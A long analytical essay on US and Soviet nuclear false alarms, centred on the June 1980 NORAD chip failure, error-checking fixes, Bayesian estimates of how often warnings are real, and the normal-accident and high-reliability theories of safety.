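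To find the fault, NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration. On the afternoon of 6 June, the false counts returned. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and two minutes later the duty officer again ordered crews to their aircraft.

This time the Pentagon's conference lasted only about two minutes and stayed at the lowest level. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. False counts kept appearing for ten minutes after the conference ended, and SAC ended its alert only after they stopped. The engine starts are harder to justify the second time, because NORAD was trying to reproduce the error.

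Investigators traced the fault to a 74175 integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. This chip stores four bits, enough for one decimal digit. In the usual binary code, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit turns one into the other.

The familiar explanation does not account for the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the six that appeared in a count at the Pentagon on 6 June. However, the same chip could have produced both digits if the multiplexer used four-bit binary, in which 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001. In each case, the chip would have had to get two bits of a zero wrong at once.

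Nobody found out why the chip had failed. Four analyses ruled out silver tarnish on its pins. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the circuit fail again in tests. By August, Brown was describing the outside experts as "all but convinced" that they had the right chip. Their confidence seems justified, since the false counts had always occurred with the same computer configuration and that chip handled the outgoing messages. But the system contained 552 circuit boards of similar design, all built to commercial rather than military standards, and Brown regarded them as its main remaining weakness.

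### Why no error check caught it

A chip failure should not have been enough to make a display show 2,000 missiles, because computers of the time routinely attached extra information to a message so that the receiver could detect damage. The simplest kind is a parity bit, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. If a fault changes one bit, the total becomes odd and the receiver rejects the message.

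The warning system used simple checks, but according to Brown's August memo, its computers removed and restored them as messages passed from one part of the system to the next. A message could therefore lose its original check, acquire a wrong digit, and then receive a new check calculated from that digit, so the receiver would not detect the error.

After the June alarms, engineers changed the programs to carry the checks all the way through. Brown warned that this was still not enough, because a burst of several errors could get past a simple check. For example, changing 0 to 6 flips two bits, which leaves the number of ones even, so a parity check would miss it.

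The stronger remedy was a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by an agreed number using a special kind of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares remainders. With a 16-bit remainder, a common choice, a well-designed check catches every burst of errors up to 16 bits long and misses only about one in 65,000 longer bursts. The check has to cover the entire route, including the multiplexer, or it will fail as the old checks did. Brown accepted a further three-month delay in returning the 427M to full operation so that programmers could install it.

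### The 427M and its auditors

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been criticizing the 427M since 1978. According to GAO's 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, NORAD began planning the 427M soon after its command center in Cheyenne Mountain opened in 1966. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required NORAD to use the standard computers they were buying for military commands worldwide, which NORAD thought inadequate for missile warning.

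Management of the 427M was also scattered. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices worked on it, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the program's managers to move to Colorado Springs.

GAO had recommended exempting NORAD from using the standard computers, planning a replacement, and repairing an unreliable power supply. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979. The simulated attack appeared on the system's displays two months later.

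The auditors attributed the false alarms to procedural errors and software design problems, and considered those of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable. They attributed the system's delays and limited capacity to poor management and unsuitable equipment. A faster computer would still have sent out false counts if its routine messages looked like attack reports and nobody checked them before they were sent.

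Hart and Goldwater were more inclined to blame the rules for buying computers. The Air Force had conceived the system in 1968 but did not bring it into service until 1979, and the senators complained that computers for missile warning were bought under the same rules as computers for payroll records. They wanted an exemption for missile warning. GAO found no link between the purchasing rules and either the false alarms or the delays, and advised against further special authority for the time being.

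The senators also found that responsibility for the warning system was divided among several Air Force commands, though they saw no evidence that this had contributed to the alarms. They were more worried about what would have happened if the false counts had come just before a real attack. The officers had quickly recognized the bad data but were confused while they searched for its source, and the senators doubted that any checklist could cover every case.

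### The repairs

After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software while engineers worked on the 427M. It also replaced the routine messages that had looked like attack reports. The new messages reported only the condition of the communication lines and had no field for the number of missiles, so a wrong digit could no longer make a line test look like an attack.

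A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts. Monitors on the outgoing lines sounded an alarm and flashed a light whenever a warning message left the mountain, so an officer could check it and quickly tell the recipient if it was false. Brown thought fixing any one of the three main weaknesses beforehand (the faulty circuit, the poor error checks or the lack of monitoring) would have prevented the June alarms or shortened them.

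SAC also changed its rules. Under the procedure in Budura's paper, it would no longer prepare its aircraft until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning, or until SAC received data directly from the satellites or PAVE PAWS. Neither condition was met in June, so under this procedure the false counts would not have sent crews to their planes.

NORAD also got the separate test center it had been refused before the November 1979 alarm. Engineers could now test software in Colorado Springs on machines with no physical or electrical connection to the live system. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the center began work on 29 September 1980.

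These changes dealt with the known causes, but GAO reported in 1985 that false events had continued. The computers at NORAD and the other command posts still did not process data identically, so two posts could receive the same warning and assess the attack differently.

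## How much should a single warning be believed?

No country has yet attacked another with nuclear missiles, so every report of such an attack has been false. An officer who receives the next report can't assume that it is false too. How far the officer should believe it depends on how often the system raises false alarms and how likely a real attack is.

### Counting the alarms

NORAD's own figures for seven years appear in a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Marsh (1985), *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*.

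| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater give the same figures for 1979. For the first half of 1980, they list 2,159 routine display conferences, 69 on possible threats, two threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

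Writers often say there were 1,152 false alarms between 1977 and 1984. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, for example, describes them as false alarms of nuclear attack, about three a week. The data came from NORAD. The political scientist Michael Wallace told Peace Magazine that the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

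The 1,152 are almost certainly the display conferences on possible threats. Those in the table add up to 999, which would leave 153 for 1984. The Center for Defense Information also counted 20,784 false indications of attack over the same eight years and said that slightly more than 5 percent had needed a second look. The 1,152 are 5.5 percent of that total.

The famous number is a count of conference calls among duty officers, and many of those calls probably concerned real missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon opened a display conference when NORAD's sensors detected a missile launch, and NORAD then quickly told the participants whether the missile threatened North America. A Soviet test could therefore add one to the total even if nobody reported an attack.

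Marsh attributes the sixfold rise between 1977 and 1983 to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and a change in the Joint Chiefs' rules for calling a conference, so the rise doesn't show that the system was getting worse.

The totals are also incomplete. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers before June 1980. It is unclear who decided that such a message was a random fault, or how.

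Marsh counts only the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms. Marsh's claim that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of these cases is wrong for at least two: the radar at Mount Hebo had reported a launch in October 1979, and the Soviet Union had fired missiles in March 1980. Marsh's count is still the most useful of the three for judging how often senior officers had to take a warning seriously. It averages slightly less than one conference a year over the whole period, and two a year from 1978 to 1980.

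### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once an alarm has sounded. Suppose that attacks happen *a* times a year on average, that the system detects a fraction *d* of them, and that it raises *f* false alarms a year. Over a long period it will produce *a* × *d* real alarms a year and *f* false ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

probability of an attack, given an alarm = *ad* / (*ad* + *f*)

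Suppose an attack comes once a century, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but raises two false alarms a year. Over 10,000 years, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise 20,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 20,099 alarms, about 0.5 percent, would be real.

Better detection would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because even a detector that never missed an attack would add only one real alarm in 10,000 years. Halving the number of false alarms would almost double that share.

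The most uncertain input is the base rate, or how often attacks happen. There have been none in the 66 years since Thule went into service. That record doesn't prove attacks are as rare as one a century, since even if they came every 22 years on average, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 66 years. But at that higher rate, still only about 2 percent of alarms would be real.

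A sensor's "99.9 percent", if it was calculated at all, usually measures how often the sensor is right when the truth is already known, which is different from the chance that a warning is real. The figure in the Thule story may have been only a description of alarm level five. Suppose a system checks for an attack once an hour and is right 99.9 percent of the time, whether or not an attack is under way. Over the 8,766 hours in a year, it would raise nearly nine false alarms. With one attack per century, only about one alarm in 880 would be real.

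At that base rate, an alarm would indicate a 99.9 percent probability of attack only if the system raised no more than one false alarm in about 100,000 years, but Thule raised its first within five days of starting operation.

### The same alarm in a crisis

If a crisis raises the attack rate to one a year, the probability that the same alarm is real rises from 0.5 percent to 33 percent, even though the sensors have not changed. That rate is less extreme than it sounds, since over the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis it would amount to a 3.5 percent chance of an attack.

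So officers are right to take a crisis into account, but they can easily give it too much weight. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) model of accidental war quotes Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, when strategic intelligence might already be positive, a false alarm from one type of sensor could therefore have produced high confidence in an attack. In the example above, that alarm would be false two times out of three.

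Blair adds that in a crisis NORAD would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since sabotage or jamming might be responsible. A solar storm like the one in May 1967 might have caused such a loss.

A crisis can also produce more false alarms, as it did in October 1962. If false alarms rose from two a year to ten while the attack rate rose to one a year, only about 9 percent of alarms would be real.

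### How sure is sure enough?

A warning that is probably false may still be worth acting on if acting on a false alarm would do little harm. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *B* the benefit of acting if the attack is real, and *C* the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting makes sense when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that saving the bombers from a real attack is worth 1,000 times the cost of starting their engines for nothing. The threshold is then about 0.1 percent, so even the peacetime alarm in the example, at 0.5 percent, would justify starting them. (The cost is higher if the other side may notice and respond.)

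Launching missiles requires more confidence that the attack is real. If a mistaken launch were only as bad as losing the missiles in their silos, the threshold would be a 50 percent probability of attack, and the alarm in a crisis would fall short of it. If a mistaken launch were ten times as bad, which still seems low for starting a nuclear war, the threshold would be 91 percent.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies similar reasoning to the attack on Pearl Harbor. In its model, a warning about Oahu could be worth giving even though an attack there looked improbable, because the decision also depended on the consequences of true, false and missed alerts. The paper acknowledges that the model cannot show whether the intelligence fed into it is accurate.

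Designers should weigh the same harms when they decide how sensitive to make a sensor. A stricter test for what counts as a missile might cut false alarms from two a year to one every five years but lower detection from 99 to 90 percent. With one attack per century, an alarm would then be real about 4 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent. Over 10,000 years, the stricter test would prevent 18,000 false alarms and miss nine more attacks.

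The stricter test is therefore better only if a missed attack is less than 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It is hard for designers to judge this without knowing how people will respond to alarms. If officers respond by sending crews to their aircraft, a missed attack may well be worse than that, and the designers should keep the sensor sensitive. If an alarm might lead to a launch, or if the country could still retaliate effectively after an attack, the stricter test looks much better.

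### When two sensors agree

Requiring a second sensor to agree can remove most false alarms without making either sensor less sensitive. Suppose two sensors each raise *r* false alarms a year, at random and independently, and an officer counts them as agreeing if their alarms come within a time *t* of each other.

The two sensors agree by accident when the second raises a false alarm up to *t* before or after a false alarm from the first. In that window of length 2*t*, the second sensor will raise 2*rt* false alarms on average. The first sensor raises *r* false alarms a year, so accidental agreement will happen about 2*r*²*t* times a year.

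If each sensor gives one false alarm a week, *r* is 52. A ten-minute window is about 0.000019 years. The formula then gives 0.10 accidental agreements a year, or about one in ten years. Requiring a third independent sensor to raise an alarm within the same ten minutes would reduce this to one in about 6,600 years.

Those figures depend on the sensors being independent. If 1 percent of one sensor's false alarms have a cause that also affects the other, that cause will produce a joint alarm 0.52 times a year, or about once every two years. That is five times the rate of accidental agreement, and engineers could easily overlook a shared cause such as the relay station in 1961.

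A narrower time window doesn't filter out false alarms that share a cause. Cutting the window from ten minutes to one would reduce accidental agreements to one a century, but the alarms with a shared cause would still come every two years. A third sensor wouldn't help either if the same cause affected it. For the same reason, five launch reports from one satellite, like those of September 1983, are much weaker evidence than five reports from independent sensors.

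The table shows how this affects the probability that an alarm is real, assuming each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm a week.

| Evidence | One attack per century | One attack per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 0.02% | 2% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 9% | 91% |
| Two sensors agree, but 1% of false alarms have a shared cause | 1.5% | 61% |

Marsh assumed that false alarms are independent. If a false alarm can last as long as an ICBM's 30-minute flight, two of them must begin within 27 minutes of each other to overlap for the three minutes that Marsh allows for a launch. With one false alarm a year, the chance that another follows within 27 minutes is about 0.005 percent. Marsh concluded that such overlaps would occur at least 19,467 years apart on average, and that the United States "will probably never" launch by accident if it waits for satellites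 and radar to agree.

Marsh was cautious in counting two false alarms from the same type of sensor as an overlap, and in ignoring the requirement that the two sensors also agree roughly on the launch and impact points. But if one false alarm in a hundred affected both types of sensor at once, there would be one joint false alarm per century, nearly 200 times as many as Marsh calculated. Six conferences are too few to measure a shared-cause rate that low, so the real interval between joint false alarms could be 19,467 years or a small fraction of it.

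### A warning network for supernovae

Astronomers have the same problem with exploding stars. When the core of a massive star collapses, it releases a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through the star almost unhindered. The light takes minutes or hours longer to emerge. In 1987, observers first saw a supernova's light about two and a half hours after its neutrinos reached Earth. Astronomers could therefore use a network of neutrino detectors to know when to get their telescopes ready, but electrical noise and other faults can also look like a burst.

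Scholberg's *SNEWS* describes a network of detectors that alerts astronomers to supernovae. A central computer sends an alert if two different detectors report a burst within ten seconds of each other. The designers decided to accept one false alert per century, weighing the chance of missing a faint supernova against wasted telescope time and lost credibility.

Scholberg found that if each detector gave one false alarm a week, the network could meet this target only if it had fewer than four detectors or required three to agree. The formula above gives the same answer. Three detectors make three pairs, one of which would agree by accident about once in 190 years. Four detectors make six pairs, and the interval falls to 97 years, just short of the target.

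The network's designers were also looking for causes that might trigger several detectors together. A later and fuller paper, also called *SNEWS*, notes that the detectors' false alarm rates can vary. As long as the rates stay below a certain level at any given moment, the designers can make accidental agreements between detectors as rare as they like, but this guarantee doesn't cover false alarms with a shared cause.

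Missile warning is harder in two ways. A burst of neutrinos crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so ten seconds is a generous window for matching detections. A radar, however, may detect an ICBM more than ten minutes after a satellite does. Supernovae are also more common than missile attacks. If our galaxy produces about two a century, two out of three of the network's alerts would be real even at the maximum false alarm rate its designers accepted.

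### From false alarms to the risk of war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war from false alarm rates. They must also estimate how people would respond to an alarm, and most of the disagreement comes from that estimate.

Bernard Bereanu's model from the early 1980s, which Marsh describes, is at one extreme. It linked the American and Soviet warning and launch systems so that one unresolved alarm would trigger all of them in turn. Marsh objected that people had to evaluate the data at every step and that a separate system controlled the missiles.

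Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey took a different approach in 1984, which they developed with Wallace in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986). According to Marsh, their 1984 model used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and the time needed to resolve each one varied. They assumed that a war would begin if officers had not resolved an alarm by the time they had to use their missiles or lose them.

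A rough calculation shows how sensitive this method is. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the earlier models, put the average time to resolve a conference at between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5. They also took from Wallace's team a best guess of about 15 minutes for an American decision during an ICBM attack. Simple queueing models assume that the chance of a conference lasting longer than a time *T* is e^(−*T*/*y*), where *y* is the average. With the 255 conferences of 1983, the number still unresolved after 15.25 minutes would be:

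- one in about 16,000 years, if the average is one minute
- about three a year, if it is 3.5 minutes
- about 20 a year, if it is six minutes

Uncertainty about the average time by itself changes the answer by a factor of more than 300,000. Marsh's main objection was that most of these conferences were not false alarms in NORAD's sense, and that an unresolved one would not automatically lead a president to launch.

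#### The 2013 model

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a more detailed model for the United States and Russia. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. In this model, a false alarm has to occur, survive the early checks, reach the country's leaders and lead them to launch. The starting events can include research rockets, faulty chips and wild animals, according to an explanation published by IEET, a technology ethics institute.

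The model estimates the risk separately for calm periods and crises. These are some of its main inputs:

| Input | Range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to resolve a display conference | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
| US decision time, ICBM attack | 8 to 25.5 minutes | Wallace's team |
| Russian decision time, submarine missile attack | 0 to 1 minute, most likely about 0 | Wallace's team |
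| Chance that leaders launch after a serious false alarm, in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

The 33 percent figure may look surprisingly high, but it follows from assuming that every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before there is any evidence. If leaders then face *n* serious false alarms without launching, the average estimate of the chance that they will launch during the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). This is one half before any false alarms and one third after the first.

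This assumption largely determines the risk in calm times. Barrett and colleagues count one alarm that reached a country's leaders in about 37 years of similar warning systems. One alarm in 37 years, multiplied by an estimated one-third chance of a launch, gives about 0.9 percent a year. Ten such alarms would give 2.3 percent. The result can never exceed one in 37, or 2.7 percent, because each extra alarm without a launch also lowers the estimated chance of a launch. In this rough calculation, the estimate depends less on the details of false alarms than on the 37 years without an accidental war.

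Historical knowledge could change the estimated risk of accidental war far more. If Russian leaders in 1995 would have waited for nuclear explosions before firing, as Podvig thinks Soviet leaders normally would have, the chance of a launch might have been one in a thousand, or less. Using one in a thousand in the calculation gives one accidental war in 37,000 years. Barrett and colleagues allow for this view with a case they call "Safe Calm", in which accidental launches happen only during crises. Their main case, "Danger Calm", includes launches during both crises and calm periods.

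The crisis part of the model also has weaknesses. Its main example, the Cuban missile crisis, lasted 13 days by one measure and 30 by another. In the model, an unresolved display conference during a crisis counts as much as a threat assessment conference. At NORAD's rates for 1977 to 1983, there would be between two and nine conferences on possible threats in 13 days. If Russian leaders have almost no time to respond to a submarine attack, nearly all of those conferences would still be unresolved at the deadline.

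But those conferences were American, and many were about Soviet missile tests, so they may be of little use in judging Russian alarms. Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. Barrett and colleagues also write that a threat assessment conference usually follows when a radar confirms a satellite's detection, but at least three of the four such conferences in 1979 and 1980 had no radar confirmation of a satellite detection.

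Finally, the model includes the possibility that one country mistakes nuclear terrorism for an attack by the other. It estimates this using three probabilities that could each be anything from 0 to 100 percent, which Barrett and colleagues admit are "somewhat arbitrary".

#### Later estimates

Two of the same researchers returned to the subject in *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018), which sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, including several kinds of false alarm. The paper does not calculate a total probability because that would take more analysis than one paper could hold. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), which reviews estimates by academics and statesmen, also emphasizes the uncertainty.

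Judgments made without a model differ widely too. The physicist Max Tegmark noted in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that some people put the yearly risk of human extinction at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 10,000. He thought a nuclear war would most likely start by accident, but wrote that nobody knew how likely such a war was.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected estimates of imminent nuclear war made in autumn 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, which ranged from 1.6 to 17 percent. The lowest came from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within 12 months, and the highest was Tegmark's, for a global nuclear war. Forecasters also disagreed when they answered the same question. Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 percent, and the forecasting company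 Good Judgment put it at 5. Russia did not, but that is weak evidence for either number, since both groups had thought this outcome more likely. These forecasts also mostly concerned deliberate use, so they can't test the models of false alarms.

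## Were the false alarms caught by good design or by luck?

Every estimate of the risk of accidental war depends on how people respond to alarms. No false alarm has yet led to a launch, perhaps because training and independent data let officers recognize almost any error. They may also have benefited from luck, such as a quiet week in world politics or a chip that failed in an obviously random way.

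### The case for the system

Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, they wrote, but "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented anything irrevocable. They expected more false alarms and were prepared to rely on the officers' collective judgment. They also wanted to keep the command that decides whether the country is under attack separate from the command that responds.

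Brown made much the same case to Carter. According to the National Security Archive, he warned that an unrelated malfunction might set off another false alert, but he trusted the "human safeguards", meaning the people who read and judged the data. In the part of his memo that Time later printed, he saw "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" based on ambiguous computer information. Edmund Muskie, Vance's successor as secretary of state, gave the Soviet ambassador the same assurance that month.

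Brown's promise would not cover a false alarm on which the sensors agreed. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were ambiguous because officers could check them against satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

In *“On the brink”—really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) extended the optimistic reading to the whole nuclear age. He reviewed a few dozen alleged close calls since 1945, including 12 technical incidents, and concluded that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been careful. He rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

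That fits the cases if distance means the number of decisions still to come before a launch. In September 1983, at least three higher command centers and the country's leaders stood between Petrov and any order to launch. But several decisions offer much less protection than they seem to if everyone making them relies on the same mistaken warning.

In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, defense consultant Peter Huessy calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". He was arguing against proposals to scrap America's land-based missiles. His best evidence is that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president. He also writes that no "threat conference" has ever taken place, but Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences, so he is wrong unless he means one involving the president.

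Huessy also argues that the United States requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor and that its forces are "postured so we can always wait". He allows one unlikely exception, a massive missile attack on the American homeland, in which a president might consider launching on warning. NORAD's displays showed a massive attack in November 1979, and SAC's did in June 1980. Both alarms were recognized as false because the sensors had detected no missiles, and the general policy of waiting was never needed.

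### Normal accidents

The main theory on the other side comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." In his book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow identified two properties that make a technology prone to such accidents:

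- **Interactive complexity:** the parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand.
- **Tight coupling:** one step follows another so quickly, and in such a fixed order, that people have little chance to stop a fault from spreading.

In a system with both properties, Perrow argued, small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, and he did not mean that they are frequent. (He compared them to dying, which is normal although each person does it only once.)

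A system can fail even when all its parts work as intended. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. By her account, the landing legs produced a brief, expected signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed.

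Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. The false alarm at Moorestown fits the theory well, since the test tape and the satellite were both harmless until they coincided. Sagan found another example from three days earlier in the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a person, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, also treats malfunctioning organizations as a possible cause of inadvertent war in that crisis, because many layers of both militaries could act on their own.

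#### Safeguards that add hazards

Sagan argues that an extra safeguard can create a new way for the system to fail, and his best example involves Thule. During the 1960s SAC kept a bomber flying near the base so that, if contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 on this mission, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away.

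If the plane had hit the radar and one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, SAC would have lost contact with both Thule and the crew who were supposed to explain why. The bomber was a safeguard that added this danger, but the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion. Leveson counts the crash among the incidents that show how well engineers had designed the bombs.

The false counts of June 1980 had a similar origin in NORAD's routine line tests, which sent a constant stream of zeros that a faulty chip corrupted. Podvig points out in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that this "clever feature" of constant testing gave the system a new point of failure.

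#### Organizations that explain errors away

Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* draws on research into how large organizations behave. Their members follow routines, look for problems where they have found them before, and can focus so much on a narrow measure of success that they neglect the larger goal. One such measure for SAC was how quickly crews could reach their aircraft, which may help explain why it sent them out again on 6 June 1980, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error.

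Sagan also argued that officials would rather blame a cheap chip or the wrong tape than admit that parts of the command system were badly designed. In an example given by the National Security Archive, the State Department told NATO in a cable about the November 1979 alarm that American fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

The internal record is more favorable to the Pentagon than this suggests. Brown told Carter about the weak error checks and the lack of monitoring as well as the chip, and NORAD fixed all three. Officials learned from faults that had already caused trouble. But in March 1980 NORAD had assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November alarm, and within three months a different fault set off the next one.

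#### Checklists and judgment

Perrow saw a dilemma in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. People on the spot need to improvise when parts of the system interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling leaves no time for this, so responses must be rehearsed and centrally controlled. Hart and Goldwater faced the same problem when they asked whether training could give officers the right balance between checklists and judgment.

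Podvig thinks the officers deferred to the checklist too readily on 3 June 1980. NORAD had given an all-clear at 2:28, yet the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference 21 minutes later. Podvig considers the senators' explanation, that this was a way of closing the incident, far too generous. He suggests the officers might have done better if their checklist had included an option for a display they neither trusted nor understood.

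This weakens Brown's argument without refuting it. The officers recognized the error, and nothing irreversible happened. But they were slow to act on what they knew, and an airborne command post took off because of the delay.

#### Coupling as a choice

The time available to correct an error depends partly on policy. Bruce Blair complained that launch under attack weakened the need for confirmation, which in Perrow's terms is tighter coupling. A government that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating has time to correct a false warning, because a faulty chip can put 2,020 missiles on a display but cannot cause an explosion in North Dakota. If the government is ready to fire earlier, it must judge the warning correctly within minutes.

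For this reason, Podvig considers the Soviet Union's preference for retaliation perhaps its most important protection against false alarms. The preference weakened the link between a warning and a launch. Soviet designers also tried to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This goal shows that they took the problem seriously, but it isn't evidence that they achieved it.

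### The reply from high-reliability researchers

Aircraft carriers have better safety records than Perrow's theory alone would predict, given that their crews launch and land planes on a small, crowded deck under constant time pressure. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, began with the common finding that most organizations doing such work "will fail spectacularly at some point". They and their colleagues at Berkeley studied carriers because some hazardous organizations were doing far better. One explanation they found was that formal rank governs routine work, while informal networks take over when something unexpected happens.

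Sagan summarized their position fairly. He wrote that they thought organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties," and did not assume people are perfectly rational. The conditions for this include leaders who put safety first, independent backups, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training and a habit of learning from near misses.

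Sagan set the two theories against each other, and La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that he had created a false dichotomy and made a straw man of their work. They had tried to explain how certain organizations performed so well, and had not claimed that such organizations could never have a disaster.

American missile warning met some of the Berkeley researchers' conditions. The direct sensor data at SAC and the Pentagon were the kind of independent backup the researchers recommend. Duty officers also got plenty of practice, with an average of more than four display conferences a day in 1979.

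However, an aircraft carrier's crew learns within seconds whether a landing was safe. Warning officers have dealt with false alarms, missile tests and exercises, but never with a nuclear attack. They have learned from this to reject warnings, but they cannot find out whether they would accept a true one.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the Berkeley findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. In a related paper, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that the two schools have failed to address each other's arguments, partly because they did not separate reliability from safety. Equipment is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but it can do that and still cause harm. For example, in November 1979 NORAD's communications reliably transmitted a simulated attack to SAC and the Pentagon.

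Leveson thinks that false alarms have caused no disaster mostly because engineers designed nuclear command systems very conservatively, with simple and separate parts. Her explanation is more convincing for the bombs than for NORAD's 427M computer system, which the Air Force accepted despite auditors' criticism.

Neither school accuses the officers of incompetence. At the end of his book, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the American military had done its job "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected. The schools disagree about how far good management can reduce the risk. Since neither theory predicts how many false alarms or near misses there should be, counting them cannot show which is right.

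### What exposed each alarm

A better test is what showed each alarm to be false, and whether it would have done so in worse conditions. Podvig describes two Soviet alarms that belong with the better-known cases. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, while showing the system to a visiting Communist Party official, ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Command centers up to the General Staff received a report of a missile attack from China. A higher command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Podvig does not explain how officers recognized either error.

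The other main cases can be sorted by the clue that exposed them. Some alarms appear more than once because officers had several clues.

| Clue | Cases | In a crisis | If a missile had really been launched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No predicted impact | Thule, 1960 | Still works | Misleads if the computer cannot work out a real missile's path |
| Predicted impact time passes | Moorestown, 1962; Mount Hebo, 1979 | Works only if leaders wait | Gives the answer too late |
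| Other sensors detect nothing | November 1979; June 1980 | Works if the sensors are running | Misleads if they are blinded or out of range |
| Displays disagree | June 1980 | May look like sabotage | Misleads if a fault and an attack coincide |
| Further tracking | March 1980; Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Works if there is time | Works |
| Too few missiles | September 1983; Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Less convincing | Misleads in a small attack |
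| No political reason to attack | September 1983; 1995; perhaps Thule, 1960 | Fails | Misleads in a surprise attack |
| An expert knows another cause | Solar storm, 1967 | Works if the expert is available | Misleads if both happen together |

Clues that depend on physics remain the most reliable in a crisis. The Moon would have risen just as slowly over Thule during the Cuban missile crisis, and the computer would still have found no point of impact.

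#### Silent sensors

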